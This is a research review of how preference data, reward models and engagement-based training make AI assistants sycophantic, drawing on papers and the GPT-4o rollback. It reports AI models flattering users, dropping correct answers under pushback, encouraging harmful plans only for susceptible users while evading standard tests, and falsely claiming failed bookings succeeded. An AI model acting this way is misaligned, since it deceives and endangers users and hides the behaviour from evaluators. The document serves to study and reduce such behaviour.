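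Two other patterns are consistent with this explanation. The grader also recorded how open each user seemed to correction. Although Chatbot Arena produced the largest margin for agreement, its voters favoured the less agreeable answer by 3.5 points when users made invalid claims but seemed to invite criticism. The margin also varied with the stakes, or how much harm a mistaken answer could do. From low-stakes to high-stakes claims, the margin for agreement rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. Perhaps people with a real decision to make want support for it, while someone playing the part of a user thinks mainly about the possible harm.

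This remains speculation, because the datasets also differ in their topics, their models and the people they recruited. The Community Alignment raters also weren't consistently tough on errors. Those in the United States favored agreement with invalid factual claims by 10.1 points. A direct test would show everyone the same pairs of answers, but randomly assign some people to rate answers to messages they had just written and others to rate answers to a stranger's messages. If the writers chose agreement more often, their role would be the cause.

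### Does human feedback teach flattery?

Read broadly, this evidence suggests that people generally prefer agreement, so training on their choices teaches assistants to flatter. The direction of the results supports this reading. Chosen answers were more agreeable in all three datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded, whichever model did the grading. Cheng and colleagues also found more social sycophancy in preferred answers.

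The narrower reading, that people favour undeserved agreement only in some situations, better describes what they chose. The margins for such agreement were close to 2 points in two datasets and near zero in the third, and people often had good reason to prefer the more agreeable answer. But Chatbot Arena voters did reward undeserved agreement in some situations, and one of these was a user's quarrel with someone who wasn't there to object. If a developer's users often ask about such quarrels, the 2-point average may understate how much their choices reward undeserved agreement.

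Even when people choose appropriately, a reward model could learn to favour agreement for its own sake. If most users in a dataset are right, the better answer will usually agree with the user. A model that cannot tell which users are right might then learn to give extra points for any agreement, including agreement with the bread-stall owner's $9,500. Shapira and colleagues call this an "agreement is good" heuristic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recognise the risk and recommend checking the balance of claims before training.

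Sycophancy can also begin before a model is trained on raters' choices. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 open checkpoints from five model families. Every model that had completed only pretraining already shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt. These models mostly kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason, but every version with further training gave way more often than the model it came from.

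Everyone who wrote the October 2026 paper works or worked at Meta, which makes an assistant and has an interest in finding that human feedback does little harm. One of them, Smitha Milli, led the Twitter audit. She and two co-authors also helped create Community Alignment, the dataset with the smallest margins, and the paper recommends more representative pools of raters and sampling designed for diversity. These connections deserve some weight, but they don't make the figures wrong, and other researchers can grade the same public data. The 2023 team had a similar connection to its subject, but it reported a flaw in its own company's data and reward model.

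The study of people's choices involved no model training, so it cannot show what an assistant would learn from those choices. The same researchers did train models, but they used an automated judge's scores.

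## Does training turn a slight preference for agreement into a habit?

People who compare two answers favour undeserved agreement only slightly, but an assistant trained on their choices can agree at a very different rate. If raters choose the agreeable answer 55% of the time, the assistant may agree with far more or far fewer than 55% of false claims. In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues worked out when training on such choices makes an assistant more sycophantic.

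### How a small reward gap grows

Suppose raters compare two replies to a user's false claim, such as the bread-stall owner's $9,500, and in 55 of 100 comparisons they choose the reply that agrees with the user. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this means the agreeing reply's reward is higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.20 points.

The developer then trains the assistant to earn a high average score, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. This trade-off has an exact solution:

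new chance of an answer ∝ starting chance × exp(score ÷ penalty strength)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", because the chances still have to add up to 100%. If all agreeing replies have one score and all corrections another, the odds of agreeing follow directly:

new odds = starting odds × exp(reward gap ÷ penalty strength)

A starting model that agrees with 30% of false claims has odds of agreeing of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the exponent is 0.20 ÷ 0.1 = 2, so training multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4. The new odds are about 3.2 to 1, which means the trained model agrees with about 76% of false claims.

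The table repeats the calculation for other penalties. The raters' preference is 55 to 45 in every row.

| Penalty strength | Odds of agreeing multiplied by | Rate of agreement after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.2 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 39% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 54% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 76% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 96% |

The preference grows because the reward model turns a narrow majority into a fixed bonus for agreement. The trained model can earn that bonus on every answer, and only the penalty limits how often it agrees. At a penalty strength of 0.1, even a 52 to 48 preference would raise the rate of agreement from 30% to 49%.

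The result also depends on how often the model agrees with false claims before training. A model that starts at 1% would reach only 7% under the same training, and one that never agreed would not change. Shapira and colleagues infer that the effect nearly disappears when the starting model is sure of its answer regardless of what the user believes.

### Why real systems move less

The jump from 30% to 76% assumes that raters have the same preference on every prompt, that the reward model learns it perfectly from unlimited comparisons, and that training continues until it reaches the exact solution. Developers usually stop much earlier, and a model of limited size may be unable to represent the solution. On many prompts, raters also recognise the error and prefer the correction, so the correction gets the higher reward.

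Developers also combine several rewards. A correctness reward worth 0.20 points would cancel the gap in the example, so changing how rewards are weighted, as in the GPT-4o update, can have a large effect. The effect of a penalty of 0.1 depends on the scale of the scores. If the developer halves all the scores, the gap falls to 0.10 and the same penalty multiplies the odds by 2.7 instead of 7.4.

Scores also vary among agreeing replies and among corrections. Shapira and colleagues prove that training increases agreement exactly when the average value of exp(score ÷ penalty strength) is higher for agreeing replies than for corrections. When the penalty is strong, this amounts to agreeing replies having the higher average score, but when it is weak, a few exceptionally high scores can determine whether agreement increases.

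More optimisation doesn't always produce more flattery. Suppose, for example, that every agreeing reply scores 1, while nine corrections in ten score 0 and the tenth, which is superbly clear, scores 5. The average correction then scores 0.5. With a penalty strength of 10, agreement rises from 30% to about 31%. With a penalty strength of 1, it falls to about 7%, because the weaker penalty lets training change the model enough to make the superb corrections common.

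The same paper covers the method that generates several answers and shows the user the one with the highest score. With this method, only the order of the scores matters. If 30% of a model's answers agree with the user, and every agreeing answer outscores every correction, even by a hundredth of a point, the user will see an agreeing answer whenever the model generates at least one. The chance of that is 76% with four answers (1 − 0.7⁴) and over 99% with sixteen.

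### When raters' choices create the gap

Shapira and colleagues show that a reward model doesn't necessarily score agreement higher just because raters usually choose it. The result depends on the log-odds that raters choose an agreeing reply over a correction, averaged over all such pairs. Log-odds give great weight to pairs where raters overwhelmingly choose one reply, so a few strong preferences for the correction can outweigh many slight preferences for agreement.

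Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies are polite and beat a correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is so crude that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of pairs. The polite replies score about 0.41 points above the corrections and the crude one about 4.6 points below, so agreement scores about 0.09 points lower on average. Gentle training would therefore reduce agreement, whereas a forecast based on the preference margin, which only counts wins and losses, would wrongly predict an increase.

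This result holds if the Bradley–Terry formula can reproduce the raters' choices. It can't if, for instance, most raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. For such cases, Shapira and colleagues prove only that agreement still scores higher on average if the raters' preference for it is large enough to outweigh the formula's errors.

They also suggest why raters might favour agreement with a false claim. A rater may like the kinder reply, or may share the user's mistake and choose the reply that matches it. The second cause should be strongest when the user is also the rater, since she is certain to hold the belief in her own message. They therefore conjecture that training on users' ratings of replies to their own messages produces more sycophantic assistants than training on strangers' ratings. The high margins in Chatbot Arena, where users rate replies to their own messages, are consistent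 with this, but nobody has trained matched models to test it.

### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested how often a reward gap favours agreement in practice. They took factual questions and added either a mistaken guess by the user or an objection to the assistant's correct answer. In one example, the user asked whether muscle can turn into fat and guessed that it can. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 replies when instructed to support the user's position and 64 when instructed to be accurate. Three public reward models, trained on human comparisons, then scored the replies.

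The questions had known answers, yet the three reward models gave agreement with the error a higher average score than the correction on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three, although the largest had almost twenty times as many parameters as the smallest.

Part of the gap may be due to style. The instructions to agree could have produced more confident or more encouraging prose, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or strength of sentiment. A reward model that gives encouraging prose higher scores would then appear to favor errors.

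The researchers next tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. They divided the prompts into those where the reward model had scored agreement higher and those where it had scored correction higher, then generated new replies with a different model. As the reward model picked the best reply from a larger number of drafts, sycophancy rose on the first set of prompts and fell on the second. This result is partly built in, because the same reward model both sorted the prompts and picked the replies, but it does show that the gap carries over to another model's replies. A version of that model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version before that training, as the theory would predict for a reward that favours agreement overall.

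### Subtracting points for agreement

The theory also yields a remedy: subtract points from any reply that agrees with a false claim. In the example, the right deduction is 0.20 points, the size of the gap. This removes the agreeing replies' advantage, so the trained model agrees with 30% of false claims, as it did before training. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all models that agree no more often than the starting one, this deduction produces the one closest to the result of ordinary training. Other qualities that raters liked, such as clear explanations, still affect the score as they did before.

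The remedy stops training from making sycophancy worse, but it leaves the original 30%. It also requires a way to detect agreement and identify false claims, because penalizing all agreement would discourage the assistant from confirming a user's correct sum. Training may also teach the model to exploit the detector's mistakes, for example by endorsing a claim by omission.

Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction, but they cite Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman, who had found that subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy when the reward model picked the best of several drafts. No one yet knows whether the calculated deduction preserves more of an assistant's usefulness than a rougher one.

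### Training with a supportive judge

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested a related mechanism, using an automated judge instead of a reward model trained on people's choices. They asked whether rubrics for values most developers would welcome, such as supportiveness, could teach a model to agree inappropriately.

To find values likely to have this effect, the researchers started with 3,602 labels from a catalogue of values that AI models had expressed in real conversations. A language model rated how much each value might encourage sycophancy. For each of 200 high-ranking values, the model was then given 20 pairs of replies, one sycophantic and one appropriate, and predicted which reply a judge devoted to that value would prefer. The researchers picked 20 distinct values from those for which the model had nearly always predicted the sycophantic reply.

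Another model wrote the rubrics. Its instructions did not mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics came close to requiring it. The supportiveness rubric penalised replies that "challenge the user's position". The social harmony rubric favoured replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Under that rubric, telling the bread-stall owner that her plan is realistic could earn full marks.

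Llama 3.2 3B, the small model being trained, wrote eight answers to each prompt. The judge scored each answer from 1 to 5, and training made the answers that scored above average more likely. After 1,000 steps, the models whose rubrics rewarded the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test answers, compared with 37.9% under a neutral judge. The gap between a rubric and its opposite was largest for supportiveness, at 6.0 percentage points.

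These changes are small, given that the judges were sometimes instructed to reward agreement with errors. Compared with the neutral judge, the value rubrics multiplied the odds of inappropriate agreement by about 1.09, whereas the worked example multiplied them by 7.4. The changes may be small partly because training was short. With 128 answers per step, it covered about 16,000 prompts, roughly half of those available. The gap between opposed rubrics was still growing when training ended, so the final figures are not an upper limit.

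A second experiment with 20 randomly chosen values gave mixed results. Rewarding self-expression produced more inappropriate agreement than rewarding its opposite, while rewarding clinical precision or realistic expectations produced less. Optimising for a value therefore does not consistently produce flattery. The effect depends on how the rubric defines the value, which a developer can check before using the rubric.

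### OpenAI's search for the goblins

A company can look for an unwanted incentive in its own rewards without training a new model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such an investigation, prompted by a harmless fault in ChatGPT, which had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in its metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%.

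The problem became more obvious with GPT-5.4. ChatGPT offered several personalities at the time, and one of them, Nerdy, had instructions to be playful and not take itself too seriously. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions might have explained this without any fault in training. OpenAI therefore checked how each reward signal had scored the model's outputs during reinforcement learning, comparing those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs with either word in 76.2% of the datasets. This measures a reward gap for particular words rather than for agreement.

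OpenAI also tracked the words "goblin" and "gremlin" during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions. Their use grew at nearly the same relative rate in both cases, although the reward applied only to Nerdy. A habit rewarded in one setting can therefore spread to others. OpenAI suspects that later training reinforced this habit, because model-written answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning. It found many uses of both words in the examples for GPT-5.5, along with unusually many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

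The evidence is persuasive but incomplete. The 76.2% figure is the share of datasets with a positive gap, so it doesn't show how large the gap was. Outputs with goblins were probably also more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. Replacing "a little goblin in your code" with "a little bug in your code" and scoring both versions would have isolated the word's effect. OpenAI also didn't report training a model without the Nerdy reward to see whether the goblins disappeared. It retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4.

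The same comparison could test for flattery, but it would be harder. A computer can count mentions of goblins, but recognising undeserved agreement requires a grader and often knowledge of the facts. Users and employees also noticed the goblin metaphors and complained, whereas someone who receives unearned praise may have no reason to report it.

### Is training on approval the source?

Both the theory and the judge experiment start with a model that already agrees with some false claims. Researchers compare checkpoints of open models to find out where that tendency comes from. They use "post-training" to mean all training after pretraining, including supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation.

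Yao and colleagues gave their 13 checkpoints multiple-choice questions with and without a suggestion such as "I think the answer is B". They recorded whether the answer changed and also how far the suggestion had moved the model's probabilities:

lead = ln(chance of the model's own answer ÷ chance of the suggested answer)

push = lead without the suggestion − lead with it

Suppose one model gives the correct boiling point of ethanol a 60% chance and a wrong figure 30%. The correct answer leads by ln(60/30), or 0.69, in log-odds. If a user suggests the wrong figure and this shifts the log-odds toward it by 1, the model changes its answer. A second model gives the same two options 90% and 3%, a lead of 3.4, so an equal shift leaves its answer unchanged. Someone who counted only changed answers would call the second model less sycophantic, although the user influenced both equally.

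This distinction matters because post-training made the released models much more confident in their answers, multiplying the typical lead by between 2 and 20. Suggestions in the prompt therefore changed the released models' answers less often than the pretrained models' answers, even though the suggestions pushed the released models just as hard or harder. The pretrained models also gave more weight to a suggestion from a professor than to one from a stranger who is usually wrong. In 196 of 200 comparisons of this kind, they ranked the two suggestions in the same order as the released models did.

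Only part of this influence is deference. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't endorse B, but it had at least half as much effect as a professor's statement that the answer was B. Much of the influence on pretrained models may come simply from the mention of the letter.

In conversation, by contrast, it was mainly the post-trained models that changed their answers when a user disagreed. When the user objected without giving a reason, the released models dropped more than half of their lowest-confidence correct answers. When the user named another answer instead, the post-trained checkpoints switched to it on 61% to 100% of questions, and most switched almost as often when their confidence had been high as when it had been low. However, one released model, Qwen2.5 Instruct, kept most of its highest-confidence answers, so post-training does not inevitably produce this compliance.

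The training stage responsible also varied between model families. In the Tülu 3 family, the checkpoint that had completed only supervised fine-tuning gave way most often, and preference optimisation reduced the tendency. In OLMo 2, another open family from the Allen Institute for AI, the tendency grew at each stage. Imitating example answers can therefore be enough to teach a model to give way, without any reward for approval. The study covered mainly models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, single-letter answers and two-turn conversations, so models may behave differently in longer discussions.

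### Conflicting evidence about pretraining

In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about suggestions in the prompt. They tested pretrained and released versions of five models with seven kinds of misleading cue, including a user's guess, wrong worked examples and an earlier answer falsely attributed to the assistant. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly without the cue but got wrong by following it.

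In four of the five model families, the pretrained model made this error between 0.2% and 4% as often as the released one. Llama 3.1 8B made 11 of these errors before post-training and about 5,950 after it. In the fifth family, Qwen2.5, the pretrained version made about 1.5 times as many as the released version. Qwen2.5's developers had used earlier post-trained models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it, which may have passed on the habit, but Gupta and colleagues could not test this.

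Yao and colleagues try to reconcile the two results by noting that Gupta and colleagues counted changed answers and did not measure the push. This can't be the whole explanation, because the two studies also got opposite results for changed answers. With suggestions in the prompt, one found more changes before post-training and the other found far more after it, although they used several of the same models. The studies used different types of cue, and the number of errors also depends on how many questions a model could answer correctly without a cue. But a model would have to do very badly without cues for that to explain 11 errors against 5,950.

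Earlier studies had also disagreed. As Yao and colleagues recount, Ethan Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions and that training on human feedback did not change this. The blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of the tests on OpenAI's pretrained models in 2023 and found little or no sycophancy. How much deference to a suggestion comes from pretraining is therefore unsettled. The evidence is stronger that post-training teaches models to give way to objections, although one study found that smaller pretrained models abandoned about half their answers when challenged.

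### Learning to give way from neutral examples

Preference optimisation can also create this habit when the preference data don't favour agreement. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often models dropped correct answers in response to objections of varying force, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". OLMo 3 7B did so 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after preference optimisation.

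The preference data contained no obvious examples of this behaviour. Only 4% of the examples were conversations with more than one turn. A search found just 11 in which the user corrected a fact. In those, both the chosen and rejected answers did what the user asked.

The cause seems to be which model wrote which answers. For about half the data, the developers used a large model, Qwen3-32B, to write every chosen answer and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, to write every rejected answer. They assumed the large model's answers would be better and didn't ask anyone to compare them. Training on such pairs rewards any trait that is more common in the large model's answers than in the small one's. The large model was better, but it also gave way to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one.

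To test this explanation, Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of writers. The relative difference in how often the two writers gave way accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in how often the trained models did. When they reversed the labels, so that the tiny model's answers became the chosen ones, the trained model gave way in 0.6% of cases, compared with 35% under the original labels. Training a model to imitate the chosen answers, without using the rejected ones, raised the rate less than half as much.

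Larger models tend to be both more capable and more sycophantic, so the correlation alone doesn't show which difference the trained models picked up. Whichever it was, the signal was spread thinly over the whole dataset, so removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples had little effect, and a developer who checked for flattering answers would have found nothing wrong.

Giving way became slightly less common at the preference stage in the released Tülu 3 models, for which an AI judge chose between answers from many models. This agrees with Yao and colleagues' findings. When Blank and colleagues replaced those answers with ones from the large and tiny Qwen models, the rate of giving way more than doubled. The habit can therefore come from a developer's choice of which models write the answers, as well as from raters' liking for agreement. An audit of human choices alone would miss the first of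 these causes.

### What a profile of the user adds

An assistant's training is complete before it reads a user's message, but what it reads can still change how readily it agrees. Many assistants place remembered facts about the user before each message. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the effect of long conversations and also gave 14 models a short profile of an invented user. For the bread-stall owner, such a profile might say that she has left a teaching job, is proud of her baking and hopes to support her family with it.

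| Text placed before the user's message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| One-paragraph profile of this user | +7.0 |
| The same profile, then a long conversation with this user | +3.5 |
| The same profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.4 |
| A long personal conversation, without a profile | +1.7 to +2.6 |
| A long technical conversation, without a profile | −1.5 |

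A profile had little effect unless it matched the person asking, whereas personal conversations raised the rate even when they were with a different user. Profiles also had less effect when a long conversation separated them from the message.

The matching profile had the largest effect on GPT-4o Mini and almost none on Claude 4.6 Opus. Without a profile, the models' rates already ranged from 0.2% to 48%.

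The 7-point increase is larger than the 2-point difference that the value rubrics made compared with a neutral judge, but the two experiments used different models, and the short training run may have understated the rubrics' effect. Training could still be the deeper cause of the profile experiment's result, because all 14 models had completed post-training, which may have taught them to adapt their answers to the person they are addressing. Giving the same profiles to successive checkpoints of an open model would show when the model starts adapting its answers this way.

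## What happens when live user feedback becomes a reward or a release test?

An assistant that has read the bread-stall owner's profile can adapt its answer to her pride in her baking. If she presses thumbs-up or comes back the next day, the company learns that she liked the answer. The company can use reactions like hers as a reward in training, or to decide which version of the assistant to release. Both uses are closer to engagement-based ranking than paid comparisons are, because the objective comes from what people do while using the product.

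### A chatbot rewarded for keeping people talking

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional heroes. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company optimised these characters for engagement. The company started with GPT-J 6B, a small open language model, and fine-tuned it on novels because training on ordinary conversations had made it bland.

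The main experiments labeled messages automatically, without human raters. A chatbot message counted as engaging if the user kept talking after it, or if the user didn't press the button for a different reply. A reward model learned from millions of these labels to predict how a user would react to a new message. The chatbot then drafted four versions of each reply, and the app sent the one with the highest predicted score.

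The company tested three versions of the reward by randomly assigning new users to one of them or to the same chatbot without a reward model, and followed the users for 30 days.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't request another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
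| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of the plain chatbot's users were still using it on day 30, a 30.3% increase would raise the share to about 13%. The margin of error on the retention figures is about 4.5 percentage points.

The reward that lengthened conversations the most was the least effective at bringing people back. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) reports a similar tension among users of Zo, an earlier Microsoft chatbot. The 10% of users with the longest sessions started fewer sessions than average. This is only a correlation, but together the two results suggest that "engagement" covers several objectives, which can favour different answers. A company that rewards long chats may train a different assistant from one that rewards daily visits.

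Chai also tried rewarding replies that were predicted to get good ratings from users, who could give one to four stars. Conversations grew about 10% longer when the target was at least three stars, but there was no clear difference when the target was four. Since 84% of ratings were already four stars, the useful information was in the low ratings.

The study is good evidence that a company can turn users' behaviour into a reward and that this makes them return more often. But Irvine and colleagues did not measure flattery, hostility or accuracy, so we can't tell whether the replies that brought users back were more sycophantic or just less dull. People chatting with a fictional character also want something different from people asking about a business plan. The exact figures need some caution too, because the paper still has "X%" in places where there should be results.

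### Training on simulated thumbs-up

By late 2024, developers were increasingly interested in training general assistants on users' reactions, which were free to collect. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what such training could lead to. Micah Carroll, one of the two lead authors, had also worked on the Twitter audit.

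The experiments began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model whose safety training made it behave acceptably in nearly all of the tests. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The training method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, needs only single conversations marked good or bad, the form that thumbs-up and thumbs-down data take. After each round of training, the updated model held new conversations and received new ratings.

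The researchers built four settings in which a user might reward a bad answer:

- *Therapy.* A user wants encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. The model learned to encourage him.
- *Booking.* A user asks for a flight, but the booking tool fails where she can't see it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk her out of the trip.
- *Advice.* A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and rates the rest of the conversation more highly if he enjoys it. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
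- *Politics.* A user's question reveals her opinion. The model learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

These habits appeared within a few rounds, despite the earlier safety training. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned them too. In one sense this was inevitable, because the researchers had designed users who would reward such answers. They concede that the advice setting is unrealistic. The experiment shows that training can lead a model to find and exploit a weakness in the ratings, but it doesn't estimate how common such weaknesses are among real users.

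In the therapy setting, the researchers also made only some users susceptible, while the others gave better ratings to sound advice. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful plans while still advising everyone else properly.

Invented figures show why average approval rewards this. Suppose 1,000 people use the assistant and 20 are susceptible. Sound advice pleases 90% of ordinary users and 30% of susceptible ones, while encouragement pleases 40% and 95%, respectively.

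| What the assistant does | Approvals from 980 ordinary users | Approvals from 20 susceptible users | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives everyone sound advice | 882 | 6 | 888 |
| Encourages everyone | 392 | 19 | 411 |
| Encourages only susceptible users | 882 | 19 | 901 |

A model earns the most approval by telling the two groups apart. This raises approval by only 1.3 percentage points over giving everyone sound advice, so a company running a release test would see what looked like a slightly better product. If the company then tested the model on typical users, it would find nothing wrong.

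The model could recognise susceptible users from the descriptions the researchers gave it, which in these cases implied that the person was gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Real users don't come with such descriptions. However, Williams and colleagues report that the result held when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, and an assistant that remembers past conversations may have plenty of other clues.

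Standard tests mostly missed the problem. The researchers gave the trained models the sycophancy tests that Anthropic's team published in 2023 and a test for toxic language. Scores often barely changed, and the model trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible scored no differently from the original model.

The remedies were also unreliable. In the therapy setting, adding conventional safety data did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when it made up to three-quarters of the training data. It did improve the models' scores on the standard tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better. In the booking setting, however, the assistant stopped lying to users about successful bookings and began discouraging them from travelling, asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

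No real people took part, partly because exposing them to such models would have been unethical. The conversations were only one or two exchanges long. Five months after the paper appeared, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT trained partly on real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o became ChatGPT's standard model in May 2024, and OpenAI made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the following year. For such an update, the company tests many small changes separately, then combines them in one model. The April 2025 update changed how the model used feedback from users and its memory of them, and how recent its data was. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

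The combined model did well in automated evaluations of abilities such as mathematics, coding and general chat, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But none of the evaluations that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mainly with harm by malicious users, so they would not detect an assistant that overpraises a well-meaning user.

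OpenAI knew about the risk. As Fortune pointed out, it had included a rule against flattering users in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Some expert testers also said before the release that the new model felt slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. The update had good test results, and OpenAI released it despite the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

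The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded the model was not behaving as intended. That night, to limit the damage, it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI, the withdrawn model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first statement, quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

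### Why version HH won

OpenAI did not publish the results of the A/B test. That November, the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reported some of the missing information. The reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, many of whom spoke anonymously.

Engineers had made many candidates for the April update and tested a handful on users. According to four unnamed employees, users preferred the responses of the winner, called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected. One member told the reporters that HH had felt off, and the article describes it as too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language.

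The claim about daily visits therefore depends on unnamed sources, though it is consistent with OpenAI's public statements. OpenAI's own account says it examines usage patterns, among other things, in A/B tests. Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told the newspaper that the company pays attention to whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful to them. Neither statement confirms that HH won on this measure.

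The more strongly agreeableness correlates with popularity, the further a release test pushes a model towards agreement. Suppose a company tests five candidates, whose popularity is drawn at random from a normal distribution, and releases the most popular one. On average, the winner will be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean in popularity. If the correlation between popularity and agreeableness is 0.5, it will also average about 0.58 standard deviations above the mean in agreeableness. These increases can accumulate if the company builds its next five candidates from the winner and chooses the same way.

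The people in the A/B test liked HH, but OpenAI's most vocal users complained as soon as the company released it to everyone. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the model said it had potential. These reactions are compatible because an A/B test measures the average user, who may be happy while a vocal minority is not. Flattery may also be easier to recognise once people can compare answers and see that the model calls everyone's ideas brilliant.

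### Was the thumbs-up reward to blame?

The episode is strong evidence that OpenAI's release test failed to stop a sycophantic model. OpenAI says that positive signals from users outweighed the testers' doubts, and within days it judged the chosen version too sycophantic to keep. The test probably also favoured flattery, given what the Model Behavior team noticed about HH. But HH may have won partly because it was better at science or coding. OpenAI has not disclosed how large HH's lead was, or whether the losing candidates flattered people less.

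The evidence about the thumbs-up reward is weaker, because OpenAI changed several things at once. The company thinks user feedback probably amplified the shift towards agreement. It also says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler explanation. They write that OpenAI's teams found their training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked, but they offer no figures and don't say who told them.

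A new reward could increase flattery without favouring it, by reducing the weight of a reward that favours correction. Suppose that the main reward scores a correction 0.4 points above praise, while every other reward scores them equally. If the main reward has 80% of the total weight, the correction leads by 0.32 points. If the company adds a thumbs-up reward that also scores them equally, and the main reward's share falls to 50%, the lead shrinks to 0.20. Suppose also that the starting model praises the bread-stall plan 30% of the time. Under the formula for preference optimisation with a penalty strength of 0.1, training would reduce the praise to about 2% with the old weights, but only to about 5% with the new ones.

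OpenAI could have measured the effect of the thumbs-up reward by training the update again without it and comparing the two models, but it published no such test. It later examined how its reward for the Nerdy personality scored mentions of goblins, so it can check whether a reward favours a trait. However, it appears not to have released a similar analysis of the thumbs-up data.

The version that OpenAI restored also complicates the case against the thumbs-up reward, because it was sycophantic before the April update introduced that reward. This version, known internally as GG, dated from late March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions.

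One possible explanation is that OpenAI was already training GPT-4o on another kind of user feedback. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. In December 2025, the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reported that ChatGPT collected millions of these choices a day and that OpenAI trained on them. According to passages from the article on the blog ziyunli, people involved in the training said the company called this method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO, and the reporters credit it with much of GPT-4o's popularity.

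According to the same passages, early versions of GPT-4o that were trained heavily on users' choices did not improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning. Some employees warned that overusing this feedback could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on it for later updates because users liked the results.

If this is right, user approval had shaped GPT-4o long before April 2025, and the thumbs-up reward added to an existing pressure. OpenAI would also have been collecting people's judgments of answers to their own messages, the kind of data that Shapira and colleagues expect to be most likely to reward sycophancy. But the description of LUPO comes from unnamed people, and the reported passages omit its weight in training, which updates used it, and any comparison with a model trained without it.

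### What OpenAI has changed

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to consider blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good. It said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and would give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to let some users try certain updates early and comment on them, and to publish each update's known limitations.

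Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025, was less validating and more likely to challenge delusional beliefs. Stanford psychiatrists, working with the charity Common Sense Media, compared the two models and found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. This suggests that a company can reduce the problem if it tries.

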